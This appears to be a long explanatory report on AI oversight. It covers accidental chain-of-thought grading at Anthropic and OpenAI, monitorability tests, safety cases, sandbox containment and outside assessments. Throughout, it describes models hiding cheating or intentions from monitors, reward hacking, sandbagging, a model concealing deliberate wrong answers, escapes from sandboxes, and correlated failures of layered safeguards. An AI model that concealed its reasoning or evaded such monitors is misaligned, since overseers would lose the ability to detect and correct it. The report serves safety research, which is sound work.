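The example also assumes that the developer picks each new method at random, but in practice developers study why a model failed and adjust the method. This is better than picking at random if they fix the underlying cause. But if they keep whichever changes stop the monitor from flagging the model, they are searching for the monitor's blind spots, and over many rounds this could have much the same effect as using its output as a reward. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares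 this to a robot that removes people whose amygdala, a brain region, shows signs of anger. The people who remain after the first removal really are less angry, but if the robot continues over many generations, people evolve to produce anger in another part of the brain.

Baker and colleagues recognised a mild form of this pressure in their own work. They used the chain-of-thought monitor to find loopholes in training tasks, which they then closed. Loopholes the agent exploited without mentioning them in its reasoning stayed open, so training could continue to reward hidden cheating. They found no evidence of this effect but said it needed more study. Mowshowitz goes further and counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as pressure on the monitor.

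Taken literally, that rule would leave monitors with very little use, because a developer has to be able to respond to the problems it finds. A more practical approach is to use some monitors freely to find and repair problems, and reserve at least one for a final check that does not guide the repairs. If the developer retrains the model because the reserved monitor found a problem, that monitor has influenced the next model. The developer should then report the failure and the number of earlier attempts, and add a different monitor for the next final check if it has one.

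## What happened when monitoring leaked into training by accident?

A company can decide to keep its monitors out of training and still train against them by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a grader (ordinary code or another language model) scores each episode (one attempt at a task), and the score determines the reward. If the grader receives the chain of thought (CoT) along with the answer, it may penalise the reasoning, and the model being trained may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that they had put this kind of pressure on models they had already released.

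### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first case came to light because outsiders asked about it. In 2025 the company wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR agreed to review the report and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the review would depend on. One was that the model had not been penalised for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic first described the training pressure on the chain of thought as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

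In the published version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that its training probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It had no strict policy against this. It also describes internal miscommunications about it that became clear only through METR's questions, and says it moved away from the practice for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The discovery weakened one of the report's arguments. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding a deceptive motive, because the model would have had to devise a way to hide it without reasoning in writing. METR objected that keeping quiet about a motive might take no planning, because a model could learn the habit during reinforcement learning, especially if training had already discouraged it from writing down harmful thoughts.

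METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's evidence on reward hacking. Anthropic found that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in its code. But nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its hacks, and Anthropic could count only the hacks and mentions it had caught. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

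### Two errors in later Claude models

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still had not trained on the chain of thought. Two technical errors then affected Opus 4.6. The smaller one exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

The larger error also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the reward code had access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

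Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, and could not determine this from its tests. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with a long chain of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed to the increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same error, so comparing the two models can't isolate the error's effect.

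In another test, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well. This is good evidence that, at least in mathematics, the model does not encode hidden information in its choice of words. The test provides no evidence about thoughts the model has learned to leave out, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

According to a reader's comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. The reduction made no significant difference to SHADE-Arena results or to one group of monitorability tests. This is mild evidence that the exposure did little harm, though the two models may differ in other ways that hide an effect.

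Readers also disagreed about whether the graders had used the reasoning at all. One argued that it was irrelevant to tasks with a checkable result, such as a spreadsheet total, which a program can check without using the reasoning. Another replied that a language model acting as a grader might well penalise a stated plan to cheat, even if it was instructed only to judge whether the model had completed the task. Anthropic says that the graders sometimes included preference models, which are trained to judge the quality of answers. The reasoning could therefore have affected some of the rewards in the 8%, but probably not all of them.

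Anthropic reserves its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment as a final test, and does not train models against them. When one of these checks reveals a problem, staff build a simpler test that recreates it, then use different data to correct the model. This policy follows the principle of the held-out monitor, but it governs how staff use a monitor's findings, so it could not prevent a software error from sending the chain of thought to a grader.

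### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be misaligned. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, its staff argue that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the small error in Opus 4.6. They speculate that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. They estimate that noticing the larger error would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

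They are mainly concerned about future models. If developers can't ensure that training follows their plans, they may trust a safety test without realising that the test has influenced the model. This becomes more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, which may be careless or even try to undermine safety efforts. Anthropic similarly admitted in its own report that its recent errors reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

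Redwood Research conceded that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought, so it did not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work. That limited reliance also limits how much false assurance the errors could have caused. Anthropic had already said that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. But it argued that a model would find complicated covert tasks harder if it could not reason about them in writing. The errors matter less to that argument, because a model that learns to leave a thought out of its written reasoning doesn't necessarily learn to do the task without it.

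In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. Redwood had some evidence for this, since OpenAI's models often wrote openly about intending to misbehave. But the following month, OpenAI reported that it had made a similar mistake.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought when training reasoning models. In May 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new automated system had found breaches of the policy in earlier training runs. The breaches affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it "cannot rule out effects which are harder to measure".

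OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes two main lines of evidence. First, giving the affected graders access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the rewards. Second, the models' monitorability score, which combines a monitor's sensitivity and specificity, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

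Outsiders can examine how the score works because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test datasets and the code for calculating the score. To repeat the measurement on OpenAI's models, outsiders would also need the models' original reasoning.

### How much this negative result was worth

Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. For illustration, suppose a reader had put the probability of a serious hidden problem at 2%, then raised it to 12% on learning of the grading. Removing 80% of that increase would lower it to 4%. Under the earlier formula, a test with a specificity of 0.95 would need a sensitivity of about 0.71 to have the same effect. This example indicates what Redwood meant by "moderately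 strong evidence".

The remaining concern is partly that the grader comparison could miss small effects. OpenAI compared a grader that could see the chain of thought with one that could not. The two agreed about as often as a pair of graders that could not see it and had slightly different instructions. Redwood thinks the graders in that second pair could plausibly disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores.

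An effect of that size could matter in a long training run, because random differences between scores tend to cancel out while a small, consistent penalty adds up. Let N be the amount of training, f the share of it in which graders saw the reasoning, and e the size of the reasoning's effect on rewards relative to their total variation. Redwood estimates that this training puts about as much pressure on the reasoning as f × e × N of training in which the reward depends only on the reasoning.

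The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Redwood supposes that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, and that each token in the affected episodes put 1% as much pressure on the chain of thought as a token of training on the chain of thought alone. Under those assumptions, the total pressure would equal that from 1.5 billion tokens of training on the chain of thought alone. This may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. Redwood says the run's true scale is the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post, and that OpenAI withheld it for commercial reasons.

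The monitorability score could also miss the change that matters most. In Redwood's example, the model admits to power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Affected episodes make up 1.5% of the run, so this happens in 15 of every million episodes. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model gradually stops making these admissions, but the rest of its reasoning stays the same. Its monitorability score would not change, and the grader comparison would probably not detect a difference in one score out of a thousand.

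OpenAI ran experiments to address the question of scale by deliberately putting pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than training any of the released models did, and the pressure did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear after much less training, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test them too.

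Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging action, because the model would need to reason about how to carry it out. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of misaligned goals. They might then trust the model too much and pass its faults on to later models trained on its outputs.

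### Three ways to treat missing information

A company's report on its own mistake usually leaves out some relevant facts. Redwood describes three ways an outside reader can deal with this, and each would lead them to treat OpenAI's post differently.

- *Assume the best.* The reader supposes that the missing facts support the company's conclusion. On this reading, Redwood finds OpenAI's post very reasonable.
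- *Ignore undefended claims.* The reader gives no weight to a reassurance unless the company supplies evidence for it. Redwood's assessment comes closest to this approach, which makes the post look somewhat weaker.
- *Assume the worst.* The reader supposes that the company chose what to report in order to persuade. Redwood says the post is "absolutely not convincing" by this standard.

For example, OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought suppressed admissions were unlikely but could not share their reasons. A reader who assumes the best would accept this and worry less. One who ignores undefended claims would keep their earlier estimate. One who assumes the worst would consider that the reasons might be weak, or that OpenAI had looked for such admissions and not liked what it found.

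Ignoring undefended claims seems the best default, because it gives the company credit for the evidence it publishes but not for reassurances. Assuming the worst makes more sense when a release depends on the company's conclusion and a mistake could be catastrophic. A reader can do this without believing the company is dishonest, by asking whether the published evidence would convince someone who had no reason to trust it.

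Outside review can also fill in missing information. Redwood struggled to evaluate several claims in the first draft, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. For Opus 4, METR's questions had a larger effect, leading Anthropic to discover that its first answer was wrong. METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but it could interview only one person before publishing its review.

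### Checks for leaks into training

The simplest check is to record exactly what each grader receives and have someone read a random sample. Redwood Research thinks 100 samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. The table uses the earlier formula for a run of clean trials and assumes the reader always recognises a chain of thought in the grader's input.

| Share of episodes exposed | Example | Chance that 100 samples miss the error | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
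|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the small error in Opus 4.6 | 99% | about 30,000 |

The reader has to know what to look for. If they noticed only half of the exposed samples, the chance of missing an 8% error would rise to about 1.7%. Redwood suspects miscommunication could also have been a problem here, since someone who doesn't know that graders should never see the reasoning might find nothing wrong with the record.

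Targeted sampling can find rarer errors. If an error affected 0.01% of all episodes, and those episodes all fell within the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the episodes in that period. Checking about 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding the error. Redwood suggests paying particular attention to influential parts of training, such as the end. Developers can also sample each type of task separately. If a bug exposed the reasoning in every episode of one rare task, checking a single episode of that task would be enough to find it.

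Testers can also change only the chain of thought in an episode and check whether the reward changes. Software can do this for many episodes, so it needs much less human reading. Some graders give the same episode slightly different scores each time, so testers should also score the original repeatedly and look for a difference larger than this variation. Such a difference shows that the grader used the reasoning. If there isn't one, the grader may still have received the reasoning and might respond to a different change.

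The result therefore depends on what testers change. Deleting a routine calculation could leave the reward unchanged even if the grader penalises admissions of cheating. Testers could instead insert a sentence in which the model says it plans to cheat. In Redwood's example, only about one in 1,000 ordinary episodes would contain an admission of bad intentions, so adding one to every episode would make it far easier to detect a grader that penalised only such admissions. It wouldn't show how much the penalty had already changed the model.

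Both checks are easier after training has begun, because developers may not have a representative sample of tasks before then. One reader of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggested integration tests, which are automatic checks that software engineers run before putting a system into use. For example, a test could place a unique string in a dummy chain of thought and block the training run if the string reached any grader. The test would have to cover every route by which data reaches a grader, including routes that staff add later.

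OpenAI's automated scan found errors that people had missed, but it needs a positive control too. The company could deliberately introduce leaks of different sizes into small training runs and count how many the scan finds.

Even a perfect scan would detect only direct grading. Early in training, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks this kind of inheritance, or spillover from training on outputs, could easily matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading.

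## What can a safety case rest on besides the absence of a detection?

A developer that can't be sure its monitor wasn't used in training has little reason to rely on a clean monitoring record. It may still be able to argue that a model is safe enough to use, but it needs other evidence.

### The parts of a safety case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to fields such as cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a lift can safely carry ten people until its next inspection. The evidence might be a test in which the lift's cable held five tonnes. The argument explains why the test supports the claim: the car and ten people weigh much less than five tonnes, and the cable weakens too slowly to matter before the inspection.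 The case also rests on assumptions, such as that nobody will fit a different cable before then.

A defeater is a reason a safety case might fail. If an identical lift fell with eight people in it, that would count directly against the claim that this lift can carry eight people safely. A faulty gauge would make the evidence unreliable. Sound evidence that the cable is strong could also be insufficient, because a lift needs working brakes too. Engineers should list the defeaters they can think of, then answer each one or admit that they can't.

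Writers on AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published cybersecurity template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without that argument, a reader can't tell why a low test score should mean that the system is harmless.

In *safety cases*, a set of sketches from 2024, Anthropic accepts that probably nobody can give a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe. It asks for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such a limit helps with a decision only if the company has said how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and all twelve scored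 below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

### Rebuilding a weak case

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write and run code for its staff. The company argues that the agent will not seriously harm company systems, citing a monitor that checked 10,000 trial runs and flagged none. This safety case assumes, without evidence, that the monitor would have recognised a harmful action, that the agent will behave in use as it did in the trials, and that someone would respond to an alarm in time.

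The company can start again with the narrower claim that, over the next three months in one set of code repositories, the agent has a less than 1% chance of destroying or leaking important data. It then supports each step of the argument separately.

| Step in the argument | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no access to backups or live systems | Staff read its permissions and try the forbidden actions themselves | Someone grants an exception |
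| An agent that tries to leave its sandbox will probably fail | A red team attacks the sandbox, and also finds the weaknesses that colleagues planted in a copy | Someone discovers a new flaw in the underlying software |
| The monitor will notice an escape | It flags all 59 staged escapes in a blind test | A new model escapes in a way that the staged cases did not cover |
| Staff will stop the agent before it does harm | The company times unannounced drills from escape to shutdown | Some harm takes less time than the slowest drill |

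The permissions are the strongest part of this case, because staff can check them without knowing the agent's intentions. The sandbox test is still partly a negative result, since the red team found no way out of the real sandbox. But the planted weaknesses act as a positive control, showing that the team can find at least some kinds of flaw.

If the monitor's sensitivity were below 95%, it would have less than a 5% chance of flagging all 59 staged escapes. The company should test the monitor specifically on escapes, because this case relies on it only after the sandbox has failed. A monitor might catch 95% of ordinary misbehaviour but a much smaller share of the actions of an agent skilled enough to escape.

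Suppose the company can defend 10% as an upper limit on the chance that a determined agent escapes within the three months. If the monitor misses at most 5% of escapes, and staff respond too slowly to at most another 2%, an escape leads to harm at most 7% of the time. The overall chance of harm is therefore at most 0.7%, which is below the claimed 1%. The company assumed that the agent will try to escape, so it needed no evidence that the agent is well behaved. The 10% is the hardest number to defend, because it depends on the judgement of people who know the sandbox well.

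The time from the start of an escape until staff shut the agent down must be shorter than the time the agent needs to do harm. If the slowest drill took 40 minutes, monitoring can help against an attack that takes several hours. It can't stop the agent from copying a small file in a few seconds, so the company has to keep valuable files out of the agent's reach.

Finally, the company says in advance when it will withdraw the claim. The claim ends after three months, or earlier if one of the defeaters in the table occurs or staff change the model or its tools. The agent then stays off until the company has repaired the case. Without this rule, a case that was sound in January could still be in use in June, even if half its assumptions had since become false.

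### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments from inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, and much of the later work on AI safety cases follows this scheme.

In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe whatever it tried to do. DeepMind made this kind of argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such arguments nearly always depend on a negative result, since the main evidence is that the model failed at dangerous tasks. An exception is a system whose design rules out the harm. For instance, a program that can output only "fracture" or "no fracture" can't write instructions for a weapon.

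In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of causing a catastrophe, but claims that safeguards would prevent it even if the model tried. The rebuilt case for the coding agent is an example. It depends partly on negative results, because the developer has to show that a red team couldn't defeat the safeguards. But the red team can try as hard as possible to cause harm, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the model to reveal a bad intention.

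In a trustworthiness argument, a developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not try to. If the evidence is good behaviour in tests or a probe that found no deception, the argument depends heavily on a negative result. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment because the model so often recognised the tests. To support the argument positively, the developer would have to explain why its training produces a trustworthy model.

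In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers that judge a system to be safe, so they first need a reason to trust the advisers. A long record of accurate predictions would be positive evidence, but that accuracy might not extend to questions where an untrustworthy adviser would benefit from giving the wrong answer.

Clymer and colleagues expected that as models became more capable, developers would rely less on arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe and more on the other arguments. This has already begun. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, so any case for using it has to depend on the safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

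### An argument from debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), tries to positively support a trustworthiness argument. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate, in which two copies of the model argue about an answer and a judge's verdict determines the reward. If one copy makes a false claim, the other can earn a reward by exposing it. A human judge might never find the error in a long proof, but could check a single step that a debater points out. If false claims are easier to attack than to defend, training should reward honesty.

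The argument has four main claims:

- the agent has become good at debate;
- an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- the agent will not become much less honest while the company uses it;
- the company uses the agent only for work that can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the agent explored enough strategies during training. An agent could sandbag by deliberately avoiding its best arguments so that training never rewards them, and its debate scores might still look normal.

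The second claim has a theoretical gap. A dishonest debater could split a false argument into many plausible steps, one of which contains a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater might know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why. Judges also make systematic mistakes, and debate rewards whatever convinces them. The sketch therefore needs results showing that honest debaters can overcome such arguments, and experiments on how human judges err.

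To support the third claim, the company would continue debate training on samples of the agent's real work. It would have to show that this corrects any loss of honesty before the agent can do serious damage.

The fourth claim matters because a mostly honest agent could still carry out sabotage. Suppose the agent lies in 1 of every 100 answers, and sabotage requires five lies in a row. If the lies occurred independently and at random, the chance that five particular answers were all lies would be one in ten billion. But an agent that chose when to lie could tell all five in a row and then answer honestly 495 times, and 99% of its answers would still be honest. The company would therefore need to limit how much harm a few well-chosen lies could do.

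Buhl and colleagues present these gaps as open research problems, so no developer can use the argument to justify a release yet. Its main advantage over a clean test record is that readers can see which results would make the conclusion believable.

### Lessons from older industries

Engineers in established industries develop a safety case throughout a system's life, from the first design decisions to retirement. Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment and treats a system as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it at that point. In aviation, people consider an engine safe mainly because engineers designed out certain dangers. Testing confirms some of those design decisions, but nobody would accept an engine merely because test flights hadn't crashed.

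An AI developer could follow this approach by changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Before building a new kind of model, the developer's managers could also consider whether its reasoning would be harder to read. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing the work into separate cases, such as one for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), because decisions at one stage can cause problems at another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already applied the idea to both development and deployment, and counted design, training and safeguards as parts of development. Feakins and colleagues think the field has done too little to put this into practice.

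Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning to graders supports this criticism, because tests of the finished model alone would not have revealed the error. But the comparison with aviation is limited. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike, while AI developers can't yet calculate how a training decision will change a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine.

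Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk. But the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case generally treated a long negative result as proof, assuming that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years.

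Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made a similar criticism of AI safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that these critics are describing "paper safety", in which a document is used merely to approve what a company has already decided. In a proper safety case, developers search for hazards first, then report what they found in the argument.

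This is a fair account of good practice, but the Nimrod safety case came from an industry with decades of experience, so knowing the right method is not enough. A company also needs to give someone the job of refuting its safety argument, with enough time, access and independence to do it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company says developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

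Several of the guidelines protect the evidence on which a safety case depends. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitoring should have high recall (sensitivity). If a priority alert goes unanswered, the system should pause the run automatically, so that the safety case does not have to assume that someone is always watching.

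The guidelines also tell developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits above which a run can't proceed. With such limits, a developer can't dismiss a high rate as a minor caveat. But developers who keep retraining until the rate falls below the limit may only teach models to stop mentioning that they recognise a test.

Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review a safety case. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If someone finds a problem that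 could undermine it, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

This is clearer than most companies' policies in 2025, when Stelling and colleagues found that it was often uncertain who could make or veto a final decision. The dissent is also a direct answer to Leveson. A company could turn it into another routine document, so its value will depend on whether it ever changes a decision. Everyone with a veto is a senior manager who reads the same case, so they may share the same mistaken assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff.

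Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks because a developer can leave one out. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. Counting attempts would also help with the safety case, because a company that records only successful escapes can't estimate how often its sandbox stops one.

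The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not other uses of a model inside the company or its release to the public. OpenAI published them while it was still putting them into effect, so they describe what the company intends, and outsiders can't assume that every run has met them.

### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the rest of a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. The model needs more access once staff use it for practical work, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

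The stages suit different types of argument. A control argument is easiest to support during research, when the developer can restrict almost everything the model does. It becomes harder as staff connect the model to their code and messages, and by then the developer also needs evidence that the model is trustworthy. The absence of incidents during research would not provide that evidence, because the sandbox may have prevented the model from doing much harm.

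OpenAI says it learned from the Hugging Face break-in not to depend on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research system. Containment still failed on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began examining the alert three minutes later.

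IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes a central control that can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Based on the times from September, OpenAI could stop an escaped model in less than 19 minutes if a reviewer recognised the problem immediately.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A safety case based on these rules should therefore allow about an hour for a response and claim protection only against harm that takes longer.

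Unlike the replay of the Hugging Face break-in, the September incident was a test that nobody could have tuned the monitor to pass. But OpenAI can count only the escapes it has discovered, so it still needs staged escapes to estimate how many the monitor would miss.

### Embedded assessments

Outside reviewers can look for defeaters that a company has missed or would prefer not to find. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the agreements also help OpenAI keep its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, which it joined in September.

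Apollo has the task closest to a complete safety case. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes its announcement, six of its researchers will spend four months assessing four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

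Apollo can find positive support for the first claim by examining training data, rewards and records of changes to training. The second and third claims rest on finding nothing in tests and internal use, so they depend on the fourth, that the model cannot plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning. If it could, a clean record would mean much less. The fourth claim may be the hardest to establish, since Astra hid deliberate wrong answers from OpenAI's monitors when the company told it to.

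The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

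Apollo plans to publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. Listing those questions should reduce the risk of false assurance, because readers can tell whether Apollo examined a danger and found nothing or never examined it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

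OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects those conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they may sometimes leave readers without the evidence they need to judge a conclusion. Transluce's terms are stricter, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

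Critics think the access is much too limited. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors can't read the internal messaging system. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge an overpromise that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

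The restrictions matter most for claims about what has happened inside the company. An assessor can test a model without reading staff messages, but an employee may know about an incident that never reached the official records. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Even if Apollo supports all four claims, readers will not know whether managers respected a veto or whether staff paused a run when the rules required it.

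OpenAI announced the agreements before the assessors had any findings. An earlier exercise shows that inside access can be worthwhile. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

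### Can all the layers fail together?

A sceptic can object that a layered safety case only moves the problem from the model to its safeguards. The company trusts the sandbox because a red team couldn't break it, and the monitor because it caught the staged escapes. Either test could have missed something, and so could any test used to check them.

This is a good objection to any claim of certainty, but the checks don't have to continue forever. Some end in facts people can inspect directly, such as whether a machine has a network connection or an account has permission to delete backups. Others end in a measured error rate. The rebuilt case allowed for a monitor that misses one escape in twenty and a sandbox that fails one time in ten.

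A more serious problem is that the layers might fail together. The company multiplied 10% by 7% to get 0.7%, which is correct only if 7% is the chance that monitoring and response fail after a real escape. An agent that had learned how both the sandbox and the monitor worked might defeat both. If there were a 2% chance of this, the overall risk would be at least 2%, and the company could not support its claim of 1% however well each layer did in separate tests.

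OpenAI's layers may have a common cause of failure like this, because several of them use AI models. The company's strongest models attack the sandbox, and other models examine suspicious activity. If the attacking models deliberately held back, the sandbox would seem stronger than it is, and reviewing models that shared their aims or blind spots might also miss a resulting escape. OpenAI can reduce this risk by giving some of the work to people or to models with a different origin, and by planting flaws in the sandbox to check that the attacking models report them.

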